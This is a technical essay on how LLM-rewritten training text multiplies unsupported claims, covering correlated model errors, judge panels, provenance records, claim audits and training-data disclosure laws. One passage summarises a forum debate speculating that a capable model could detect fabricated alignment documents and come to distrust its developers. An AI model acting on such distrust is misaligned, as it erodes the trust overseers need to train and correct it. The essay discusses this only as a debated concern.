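Engineers face this problem when sensors share estimates. Suppose two stations monitor the reservoir's water level, and both start with the same measurement, which has variance *P*. The standard rule for combining independent estimates is

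1/*P*new = 1/*P*₁ + 1/*P*₂.

If the stations apply this rule to two copies of the same measurement, the stated variance falls by half, although nobody has measured anything new.

Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, works through what happens when two such estimators take turns sending each other their results. The variances calculated over the first five exchanges are *P*/2, *P*/3, *P*/5, *P*/8 and *P*/13, and later ones continue towards zero. The estimate never changes and is no more accurate than the original measurement. Li compares this to a rumour becoming accepted as true. Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, note that engineers call it "rumor propagation" or "double counting".

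If we know which information the stations share, we can subtract it once. The rule becomes 1/*P*new = 1/*P*₁ + 1/*P*₂ − 1/*P*₀, where *P*₀ is the variance of the shared estimate. Combining two copies of one measurement with variance *P* then correctly gives a variance of *P*.

Often the stations don't know what they share. They can then use covariance intersection, which combines estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ as follows:

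*P*⁻¹ = *w* *P*₁⁻¹ + (1 − *w*) *P*₂⁻¹

*x* = *P* (*w* *P*₁⁻¹ *x*₁ + (1 − *w*) *P*₂⁻¹ *x*₂)

The engineer chooses the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, to make the resulting uncertainty as small as possible. For a single quantity, *P*⁻¹ is 1/*P*. For several quantities, such as a position on a map, *P* is a matrix of variances and covariances. Because the weights *w* and 1 − *w* add up to 1, combining an estimate with a copy of itself changes neither the estimate nor its uncertainty.

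*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) describes the method as conservative, meaning that the stated uncertainty is at least as large as the actual uncertainty, whatever the unknown correlation, provided this was already true of both inputs. However, the method can waste good evidence. If two estimates of the water level have variances of 1 and 4, the best choice is *w* = 1, which keeps the better estimate and ignores the other. If they were independent, the standard rule would give a variance of 0.8. Covariance intersection works better when the estimates complement each other, for example when one sensor is good at measuring north–south position and another east–west. Li also describes a version that splits each error into a part known to be independent and a part that may be shared, and applies the cautious weights only to the shared part.

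A similar rule for the reservoir's year would multiply *p*₁(year)*ʷ* by *p*₂(year)¹⁻*ʷ* for each year and rescale the results to add up to 1. Combining two rewrites that each support 1931 with probability 0.60 would still give 0.60, and so would combining a newspaper and an independent encyclopedia with the same probabilities. A developer who hasn't recorded where claims come from can therefore avoid overconfidence only by also discounting real confirmation.

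### What a second model's agreement is worth

A developer could give the original web page to a second teacher from another company and see whether it also adds 1931. Agreement would raise the probability to 0.977 if the two teachers' errors were independent, but measurements suggest that such errors usually aren't.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know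 Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher rate, with models that got a question wrong picking the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

We can put these rates into the calculation. Let *B* be the probability that both teachers are right, *W* the probability that both are wrong, and *s* the probability that they give the same wrong year when both are wrong. If they agree on 1931, the probability that it is right is

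*B* / (*B* + *W* × *s*).

Suppose both teachers have a reliability of 0.6. If they fail independently, *B* is 0.6² = 0.36 and *W* is 0.4² = 0.16. But they may tend to fail on the same questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models classifying how pairs of sentences relate. With that correlation, *W* rises to 0.16 + 0.39 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.254 and *B* to 0.454.

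| How often two wrong teachers give the same wrong year | If they fail independently | If their failures have correlation 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as expected by chance with 19 wrong years | 0.977 | 0.971 |
| 42% | 0.842 | 0.809 |
| 60% | 0.789 | 0.749 |
| 87% | 0.721 | 0.673 |

Failing on the same questions does little harm unless the models give the same wrong answer. *HalluScore* (2026) measured how often models hallucinate on the same questions. Two DeepSeek models overlapped by 65.8%, while GPT-5's overlap with most models was often below 35%. These figures could help a developer avoid closely related teachers, but they don't measure how often the models gave the same wrong answer.

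The 42% rate is probably the best available guide for the reservoir, because most of those questions had nine wrong options. At that rate, the second teacher's agreement raises the probability that 1931 is right from 0.60 to a little over 0.8, which still leaves almost a one in five chance that it is wrong. Making 40 rewrites from each teacher's version would not raise the probability further. The estimate is rough because exam questions often include wrong answers designed to be tempting, while a teacher adding a year isn't choosing from a list. No one seems to have measured the rate for facts that teachers add to training text.

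Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjust for wrong answers that many models tend to give. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to a question would match anyway, and measured only the agreement beyond that. They also compared the models' writing by measuring how much better two responses compress together than separately. Pairs that shared fewer patterns in their writing tended to share fewer errors, though the relationship was modest. This could help a developer choose a second teacher. But the unadjusted rate of matching wrong answers is the right one for calculating what agreement is worth, because a match produces false confirmation whatever caused it.

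Agreement between models can still be valuable. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that consensus among separately trained models can select answers to reasoning problems better than reward models trained to grade the steps. According to its analysis, the decisive condition is that the models' errors are uncorrelated. Math problems may suit this method because mistakes can produce many different wrong numbers, much as in Tucker's seven-digit example.

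### Judges and panels of judges

A developer might use a judge model instead of a second teacher to check whether the reservoir was completed in 1931. If the judge accepts that year, the likelihood ratio is the share of correct years it accepts divided by the share of the teacher's wrong years it accepts.

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of right years and 20% of randomly chosen wrong years. Its approval appears to multiply the odds that a year is right by 4, which would raise the probability from 0.60 to 0.857. But if it accepts 50% of the particular wrong years that the teacher tends to write, its approval multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and the probability rises to 0.706. Testing the judge on random errors would make it look much more useful than it is. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used some models' answers to grade others. The judges overrated weaker models by marking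 shared mistakes as correct, especially when the judge and the model it graded came from the same company.

Adding judges helps less than you would expect from their number. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models decide which of two responses was better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used a much larger panel on tasks about the relationship between sentences. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts of future events. In the table, the effective number for the forecasts is calculated from their reported average correlation.

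| Study | Models | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | Not given here | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier and 5 open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
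| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

In Kohli's study, the nine judges' unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were individually right about 92% of the time. If two of them agree and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the answer is about 95% likely to be right, compared with over 99% if their errors were independent.

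Combining strong and weak models increased the effective number but did not always improve the verdicts. On one test, the majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. On a safety test, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The correlation between strong and weak models is low partly because two judges with very different error rates can't make all the same mistakes.

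The effective number also depends on the purpose. When Li and colleagues measured how closely the 32 judges' votes matched the spread of human opinion, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.75 people, depending on the task. A measure of how varied the judges' errors were gave between 4.2 and 6.5. The lower figures of about two apply when checking whether a year is right or wrong.

### When repetition is evidence

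A claim found on many web pages is often more likely to be true than one found on a single page, even if most of the pages copied it, so it may seem reasonable for a student model to learn frequent claims more firmly.

This can be right when people choose what to repeat. Local people may pass on a correct year and ignore or correct a wrong one. Suppose a correct year spreads from the newspaper to at least ten websites 30% of the time, and a wrong year only 10% of the time. Finding 1931 on at least ten websites would then triple the odds that it is correct, raising the probability from 0.60 to 0.82, even if nobody but the newspaper had consulted any records. This evidence comes from the copiers' judgment, so it disappears if wrong years spread just as easily. An appealing error may even spread more easily than the truth.

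A rewriting pipeline that turns every enriched page into 40 texts does so whether the teacher's year is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.60. Discarding rewrites that fail an independent check would add some evidence, but the developer should count that check once, not once for every surviving rewrite.

Agreement among rewrites is slightly stronger evidence if the teacher goes back to the original page each time. But even if 38 of 40 such rewrites give 1931, the agreement only reflects the confidence of one source. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with each model answering a question 50 times. More consistent answers were more often right, but the relationship was weak. When the older model GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a science question at least 80% of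 the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. Disagreement among fresh rewrites is therefore a useful warning of a possible error, but their agreement is only weak evidence that a claim is correct.

Generating many rewrites also makes repetition less informative in the rest of the student's training text. If ten websites give the correct year for another reservoir and the developer leaves those pages as they are, that year appears ten times, while the teacher's invented year for our reservoir appears 40 times because of a software setting.

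## Recording where each claim came from

To discount the 40 rewrites, a developer has to know that they share a source. This is much easier to record while the pipeline runs than to work out from the finished texts. A provenance record is data kept with a text or claim to show where it came from, which model produced it and what anyone has checked.

### What the record contains

For each document, the developer should record its identifier and those of its parent (the text the teacher worked from) and its root (the document at the start of the chain). The record should also include the teacher's exact version, the prompt, and the generation number (how many times a model has rewritten the material since a person wrote it). For each factual claim, the developer should record the passage in the parent that supports it, whether the teacher copied, inferred or added the claim, and the claim's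 own root.

Suppose the reservoir page describes a dam 30 meters high and 210 meters long. These are the records for the page, the enriched version, and two of the 40 rewrites.

| | Web page | Enriched version | FAQ | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | P | E | F | S |
| Parent | None | P | E | E |
| Root document | P | P | P | P |
| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Teacher | None | Teacher A, version 2 | Teacher A, version 2 | Teacher A, version 2 |
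| Prompt | None | Write a richer, more informative text | Write an FAQ | Write a summary |

A real record would include the full prompts, the sampling settings and a saved copy of the page, since the page may change. The claims need their own table.

| Text | Claim | What the teacher did | Passage in the parent | Root of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | The dam is 30 meters high | Copied | P, sentence 2 | P |
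| E | It was completed in 1931 | Added | None | E |
| F | It was completed in 1931 | Copied | E, sentence 4 | E |
| F | It is seven times as long as it is high | Inferred | E, sentence 2 | P |
| S | It is 30 meters high | Copied | E, sentence 2 | P |
| S | It turned 90 in 2021 | Inferred | E, sentence 4 | E |

The teacher copied the year from the enriched version into the FAQ, so someone who compared the FAQ only with its parent would find nothing wrong. The last column shows that the year originated in the teacher's own output. An inferred claim has the same root as the claim it was inferred from, so the sentence about the dam's 90th birthday also goes back to the enriched version, although a search for "1931" would miss it.

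To count the sources for a claim, the developer counts distinct roots instead of texts. The year still has one root after 40 rewrites, and that root is a model's output. The count is an upper limit on the number of independent sources, because separate roots can share an error.

Someone has to decide whether each claim is copied, inferred or added, usually with the help of a judge model. If nobody has decided, the record should read "unknown", because software could easily treat a blank as "copied".

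### How much detail to keep

| One record per | Contents | Extra cost | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Teachers, prompts, source collections | Almost none | Faults shared by everything from one teacher or prompt |
| Document | Parent, root, generation, teacher, prompt | A few hundred bytes per text | Heavy repetition of one page; texts based on a page that proves wrong |
| Claim | Supporting passage, copied/inferred/added, root | A model must compare each text with its parent | Added claims, and whatever the teacher copied or inferred from them |

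If a developer learned that Teacher A dates reservoirs from the start of construction, dataset records would show which datasets to recheck, but not which texts within them. Document records would show that the 40 rewrites belong together, but would not distinguish the origin of the dam's height from that of its completion year.

The records take little storage at every level of detail. For a corpus the size of the French one, with 13.6 million rewritten documents, one 200-byte record per document would take up 2.7 gigabytes, and twenty claims per document at 100 bytes each would take up 27 gigabytes. Comparing each rewrite with its parent requires much more computation. If each pair has 1,500 tokens, a judge model has to read about 20 billion tokens.

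A developer can avoid most of that work by recording claims only for texts that will be used to generate many others. In the reservoir case, the developer would check one enriched version instead of 41 texts. The teacher may still add a new error to a single rewrite, but that error starts in one text instead of 40.

### Why removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem

Developers already remove duplicates from training text, and it may seem that this would take care of the 40 rewrites. The simplest software deletes exact copies. More tolerant software divides each text into short overlapping runs of words and calculates, for each pair of texts,

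*J* = runs found in both / different runs found in either.

If *J* is above a threshold such as 0.8, the software deletes one of the two. The sentences "The dam was completed in 1931 and is 30 meters high" and "Builders finished the 30-meter dam in 1931" contain 14 different three-word runs and share none, so *J* is 0, even though they give the same height and the same wrong year.

Other software compares the overall meaning of texts. It would probably score these two sentences as similar, but it would give a version with 1934 nearly the same score, so it can't separate texts that repeat an error from texts that correct it. It would also miss a biography of the engineer that mentions 1931 once. A filter strict enough to remove most rewrites of a page would also remove the variety they were meant to add.

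### Using the record before training

The simplest use is to cap the number of rewrites per root document. A cap of five would reduce the appearances of the wrong year from 40 to 5. The student's recall of that year may fall by much less, because recall rises roughly with the logarithm of exposures, and on that scale 5 is 44% of the way from 1 to 40. The cap also reduces appearances of the correct height by the same proportion.

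A cap mainly helps to balance how often different facts appear. Our invented year would appear five times instead of 40, while another reservoir's correct year appears on ten websites. A cap does the most harm in small specialized collections, such as the telecommunications standards in *It's All Training*, where a fact may have only one source and the developer expands the text so that the student will remember it.

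Instead of deleting rewrites, the developer can give each one less weight in the training loss. One option is to use the effective number of sources from the previous section. Each of *n* texts from one root then gets the weight

1 / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is again the correlation between their errors. With 40 rewrites and a correlation of 0.9, each has a weight of 0.028. This keeps every wording in the training set, but the student learns less from all of it, including the explanations and the question formats.

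With claim records, the developer could apply the low weight only to the tokens that state a particular claim. The loss for a text would be −Σ *wₜ* ln *pₜ*, with *wₜ* equal to 1 for most tokens and 0.028 for "1931". The year would still be in the student's context when it predicts the words that follow, so the student might learn something from the year anyway. Nobody seems to have tested this on errors that a teacher added.

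Weighting by root also raises a harder problem, because it can weaken the student's recall of correct claims. Forty rewrites of the page's correct height are no stronger evidence than the page itself, so the height should get the same low weight as the year. But the developer wants the student to recall the height, and students learn facts through repetition. Ordinary training can't adjust how well a student recalls a claim separately from how confident it is that the claim is true.

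A third use of the record, which partly avoids this problem, is to remove added claims, and anything inferred from them, before the software multiplies the text. The height still appears 40 times, and the year appears once or not at all. This also removes good additions, such as corrected misconceptions and explanations of unfamiliar terms. The developer could reasonably make an exception for an added claim after someone finds a document that supports it, because the claim then has a second root. For most factual text, removing added claims seems the best use of the record, since it limits the repetition of unsupported claims without limiting the repetition of the page.

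The record also makes corrections possible. Suppose the website's owner changes the height from 30 to 33 meters. The developer can follow the parent links to the enriched version and its 40 rewrites and withdraw all 41, but that removes many correct statements along with the wrong one. With claim records, the developer can instead edit the height and the sentence saying the dam is seven times as long as it is high, which no longer follows.

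Withdrawing texts works only before training, because deleting them doesn't change a student that has already learned the wrong year. Training that student on corrected versions may lead it to confirm both years. If the dataset is public, other developers will also have copies, and they can act on a correction only if the texts came with their identifiers.

### Putting the labels in the student's text

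In all these uses, the student never sees the record. A developer could put part of it in the training text, for example by naming the teacher in a line above each rewrite. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with tags suggests that this might help, because their model learned more from definitions whose tag had proved reliable.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes the best-known method of this kind, though the method was not designed for rewritten text. It places each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, above the page's text for the first 90% of pretraining, then uses unlabeled text for the last 10%. The labels sped up learning. The unlabeled stage was necessary because models trained only on labeled text did worse when used without labels, as they normally are.

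Students retain late exposures better than scattered early ones. If a developer labels the rewrites but removes the labels in the last stage, students could learn the added claims best when nothing marks them. It would be safer to use only text without added claims in that stage.

Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied artificial languages generated from formal grammars, so the hidden structure behind each text was known. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring that structure from short prompts than models trained without them. With longer prompts, the models trained with labels inferred it about as well and did better on tasks that depended on it. The same harm might affect short factual questions, such as when a reservoir was completed, but the experiment did not test the recall of facts.

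*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) trained models to cite their sources. Every document in pretraining had a unique identifier. Finetuning then used examples in which the model answered a question and gave the identifier of the document that supported the answer. These examples covered only some of the documents, and the paper reports that models can learn to cite the others, which they had seen only in pretraining.

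Applying the method carelessly to rewrites could make matters worse. If all 40 texts had the web page's identifier, the student might answer "1931" and cite the page, which doesn't give the year. A reader would then have a false answer that seems to come from a respectable source. To prevent this, the identifier for the year would have to point to the teacher's enriched version, and that requires claim records.

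A student may learn to cite a source without learning to discount it, and none of these three studies tested whether a student gives less weight to agreement between texts when their labels show a common origin. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because usually nothing else in the training data contradicts a teacher's additions about obscure reservoirs, so the student would gain little from discounting them. It might even learn to treat the label as a sign of reliability, as it might the teacher's style.

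### Telling the model that some text was synthetic

A student also learns something about its own training from a label such as "written by a model", and people disagree about whether that is wise. The debate has mostly been about documents meant to shape a model's character. The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* discusses generated stories and articles in which AI systems behave well. Its author worries that a capable model could notice that nothing else in its training data refers to these documents, realize that its developers made them up, and start to distrust the developers. The author calls this speculative and prefers honest training data.

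One commenter on the post agrees that developers have no need to deceive the model. They could tell it that the stories are synthetic and explain their purpose. The commenter doubts that this would make the training less effective, partly because Slocum and colleagues found that a source's apparent credibility hardly mattered. The post's author supports disclosure as an easy measure, but replies that those experiments used about 20 million tokens per model, while the character training under discussion used 11 billion. Another commenter points out that a model would have to recognize the documents during pretraining, or recall them in detail later, before it could resent them. By then it would have seen synthetic text made for many other purposes and would have little reason to single these out.

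But labeling text could also teach a model to treat it as less real. The post predicts that models will treat real and fabricated documents differently, and cites the experiment with tags as evidence. If so, labeling a story about a kind AI could weaken the lesson the developer wants the model to learn.

For factual rewrites, some of that effect would be welcome. A developer wants the student to be less certain of the year 1931, but not of the height. A label on the whole FAQ covers both, so any discount the student learns will also apply to true facts. Labels on individual claims, such as "not in the source", would work better, but they would make the text less natural and might teach the student to write such labels itself.

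A general document telling the student that a model rewrote some of its training text and may have added errors would do less. It wouldn't show the student which facts to doubt, and a similar warning barely weakened the false beliefs of the models Slocum and colleagues trained. Such a notice is therefore no substitute for removing the errors, and the main reason to include it is honesty. It is true and takes almost no effort to add, and a model that can work it out anyway might as well learn it from the developer.

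### Tracing an answer back to the training text

If the student has already answered "1931", the developer can search its training text for the origin. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Allen Institute for AI that connects a model's output to matching passages among trillions of training tokens. The system uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow. Because the list is sorted, each step of a search halves the part left, so finding a phrase among a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps. The software finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training text, retrieves the documents that contain them, and ranks those documents by how well their words match.

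If the student wrote "the reservoir was completed in 1931", the search might return many of the 40 rewrites, which the developer could mistake for corroboration. With root identifiers, the software could group these results under a single root and show that that root was a model's output.

The search also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. For snippets of seven tokens, OLMoTrace did better than another method, HST, because short snippets seldom contained a renamed variable. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored between 29.7 and 45.3 percentage points lower than HST on mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the true source always comes first in the results and 0.5 if it always comes second. The changed names had broken the match into short pieces that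 many unrelated files also contained.

Rewording a sentence should have a similar effect. If the student writes that the dam "turned 90 in 2021", or uses different words from the rewrites to say that builders finished it in 1931, the search may match only common phrases. The developer can make a useful match more likely by searching for several wordings of the claim, or by searching the claim records instead of the text.

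A match also doesn't prove that a passage taught the student the claim. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example influenced a model's behavior. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution's distinctive value lies in explanation, and warns that the examples with the most past influence aren't necessarily the best ones to train on next. For the reservoir, attribution could help show whether the student got the year from the rewrites or was already inclined towards it. Matching and attribution both require access to the training text, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial models.

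### What developers must disclose

People outside the company can usually see only what the law requires developers to publish. In the European Union, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

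The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a section on synthetic data. Providers must state whether they used models to create training data, which models they used, and which types of media the synthetic data includes. They don't have to give the amount of synthetic text, the prompts, the source documents or the number of rewrites per source.

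The template also leaves two gaps for rewritten text. First, the section excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", so a provider could argue that its teacher had only cleaned or enriched web pages. Rewriting probably does belong in the section, because the Commission's examples of the exclusion are additions such as text descriptions of images, and a student trained on rewritten pages learns directly from another model's output. Second, providers list public synthetic datasets with other public datasets, and they must name one only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used in that medium. A provider that trained on 20 trillion tokens of public text could include all 486 billion tokens of FinePhrase, or 2.4%, and describe it only in general terms.

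OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an example of a completed form. It lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, along with unnamed internal and third-party models, as generators of synthetic data for training GPT-6 Astra, and says that synthetic data helps where specialized training data is scarce. It does not say whether these models rewrote documents or how much of the training text, which totals more than 10 trillion tokens, came from them.

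Compliance has improved from a very low level. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. The related tracker, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, plus 46 models that appear to need one but for which the researchers found none. It grades GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026.

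California's law, AB 2013, requires even less disclosure about synthetic data. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data generation, but explaining why is optional. They must also disclose whether they cleaned, processed or modified their datasets, and for what purpose, which should cover rewriting. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* addresses the first requirement in one sentence, stating that the company also uses synthetic data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified specific datasets.

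The law is in force, but xAI is challenging it as compelled speech. A federal judge declined to block the law in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on November 18. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that summaries of a dataset's contents won't produce accountability while the practices and standards behind it stay hidden. For example, two developers could rewrite the same pages with the same teacher and file identical summaries, even if one had removed the claims the teacher added and the other had multiplied them by 40. The EU template has an optional comments field under synthetic data, where a provider could state how many rewrites it made per source and whether it checked them. The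 summary for GPT-6 Astra has "N/A" in that field.

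## Checking rewritten text before training

A provenance record is useful only if someone has identified which claims the teacher added. People can do this for a few thousand claims, but a large corpus also needs a judge model, which makes its own mistakes. Current teachers still need checking. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarize a supplied text. The latest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates ranging from 6.5% to 19.2%.

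Even a low error rate produces many errors in a large corpus. Suppose a corpus has ten million rewrites with 20 claims each, or 200 million claims. If the teacher added 2% of these claims (four million) and 15% of the additions are false, the corpus contains 600,000 false additions. These are only 0.3% of all claims, so someone who checked 300 random claims would have a 41% chance of finding none of the false ones.

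### An audit in five steps

1. Draw root documents at random, then draw one rewrite of each.
2. Split each rewrite into single claims.
3. Compare every claim with the root document, not just with the enriched version.
4. Sort the claims into supported, contradicted and added.
5. Check the added claims against outside evidence that the teacher did not write.

Suppose the reservoir page says that the dam is 30 meters high and 210 meters long, and that some residents believe the water covers an old mill. A rewrite reads: "Completed in 1931, the 33-meter dam is 210 meters long. The reservoir supplies drinking water and covers an old mill."

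| Claim | Compared with the page | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The dam is 210 meters long | Supported | Not needed to find additions |
| The dam is 33 meters high | Contradicted | A survey gives 30 meters |
| It was completed in 1931 | Added | The construction log gives 1934 |
| The reservoir supplies drinking water | Added | The water company's report confirms it |
| The water covers an old mill | Added, since the page reports only a belief | None found |

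The claim about the mill is easy to overlook because nearly all its words are on the source page. When Huang and colleagues reviewed the French medical rewrites that their judge had flagged for invented facts, they repeatedly found hedged statements that had become confident ones. One rewrite reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline. They also found that the teacher could invent a fluent clinical story when a page contained little usable information.

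The sample has to reflect the corpus. Huang and colleagues took 167 pairs from each of three collections, but the one drawn from Wikipedia had supplied only about 0.2% of the medical pages. The share of pairs flagged for invented content, 9.0%, therefore describes the sample better than the corpus. To estimate a rate for the corpus, a developer should weight each collection by its size and each root document by its number of rewrites.

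### Splitting text into claims

The usual method comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, and annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", which are short statements with one piece of information each. Other annotators then looked for each fact in Wikipedia. The score for a biography is

supported facts / all facts,

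and a system's score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

Sentences need to be split into individual facts before checking because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts. Judging "Completed in 1931, the 33-meter dam is 210 meters long" as a whole would mean either accepting the wrong date and height or rejecting the correct length. The biographies also became less accurate as they went on, and the share of supported facts fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. An audit that covered only opening sentences, or only famous subjects, would therefore underestimate the error rate.

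Later methods changed parts of this procedure. SAFE searches the web for evidence instead of using one fixed source. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle, and it reads the surrounding sentences to do so, which helps a judge tell what "it" means in claims like "It was completed in 1931". According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact runs fewer searches by first checking how confident a model already is about a claim. This is risky for rewritten text, because a judge may be confident of 1931 for the same reason the teacher was.

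Earlier research reviewed in *CREDENCE* (2026) found that the best size of claim to split a text into depends on the model that checks the claims, and that training a splitter to suit its checker improved fact-checking scores by up to 6.24 points. The split also changes the reported rate of added claims. One added claim is 5% of the total if the splitter divides the text into 20 claims, but 4% if it divides the text into 25. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of judge or evidence source changed factuality scores more than any of the five training methods they compared. A developer who compares two teachers should therefore use the same splitter, judge and evidence for both.

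### How well judges recognize support

The main public test for checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a document and a human judgment of whether the document supports the claim. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing gives 50%, and the best published checkers reach about 79.5%.

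GauntletScore, a system sold by Hobbs and Hinson, has two fast models from different companies check each part of a claim. A slower third model also checks it unless both fast models are confident that the document supports the claim. The system counts a contradiction only if two models agree. It scored 79.51%, statistically level with the best single model at 79.45%, and its slower model alone did about as well on a sample of the claims. Small models are competitive too. In *ThinknCheck* (2026), a checker with one billion parameters reached 78.1% after training on written-out reasoning, but only 57.5% without it.

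An average of nearly 80% hides large differences between kinds of text.

| Checker and text | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore, average of 11 datasets | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| One of its fast models alone, average | 89.1% | 66.6% |
| GauntletScore, answers written from supplied passages (RAGTruth) | 84.9% | 90.8% |
| GauntletScore, summaries of news articles | 95.0% | 57.9% |
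| The same fast model alone, summaries of news articles | 97.4% | 36.8% |

The news summaries are probably closest to rewritten web pages. The source articles support 501 of the 558 summaries, and the other 57 tend to be right apart from one detail. GauntletScore caught 33 of those 57, while the fast model caught 21. Much of the gain came from checking the summaries one sentence at a time.

False alarms are an even bigger problem when additions are rare. At its average rates, GauntletScore would catch about 3.1 million of the four million additions in our example corpus, but it would also flag about 35 million supported claims. Only 8% of the flagged claims would be real additions. The rates might be better on faithful rewrites than on this test, which includes many difficult claims, but a developer would have to measure them to know.

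### From flagged claims to an estimated rate

The share of claims that a judge flags can be far from the share the teacher added. Let sensitivity be the share of added claims that the judge flags, and specificity the share of supported claims that it passes. If the true rate of additions is θ, the expected share of flagged claims is

*f* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction from 1978 that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies to failure rates:

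θ = (*f* − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity − (1 − specificity)).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 6% of claims as additions. The estimated share of claims that are additions is (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.039, or 3.9%. Nearly half of the flagged claims are false alarms, and the judge misses additions that make up 0.8% of all claims.

To measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some of the same claims it labeled, including claims it passed. Huang and colleagues reviewed only flagged pairs, so they can't tell from their audit how many inventions the judge missed.

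Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty from this labeling. If the judge checks *n* claims, and people label *m*₁ added and *m*₀ supported ones, the approximate standard error is

√[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1),

where *q*₁ is sensitivity and *q*₀ is specificity. Suppose the judge checks 10,000 claims, and people label another 2,500 random claims, of which about 100 turn out to be added. The standard error is then 0.0057, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.8% to 5.0%.

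But the 2,500 human labels alone would have given a narrower interval, about 3.1% to 4.7%, so the correction may not be worth the effort for a single estimate of a rare problem. It becomes useful if the developer can reuse the measured sensitivity and specificity for later batches from the same teacher.

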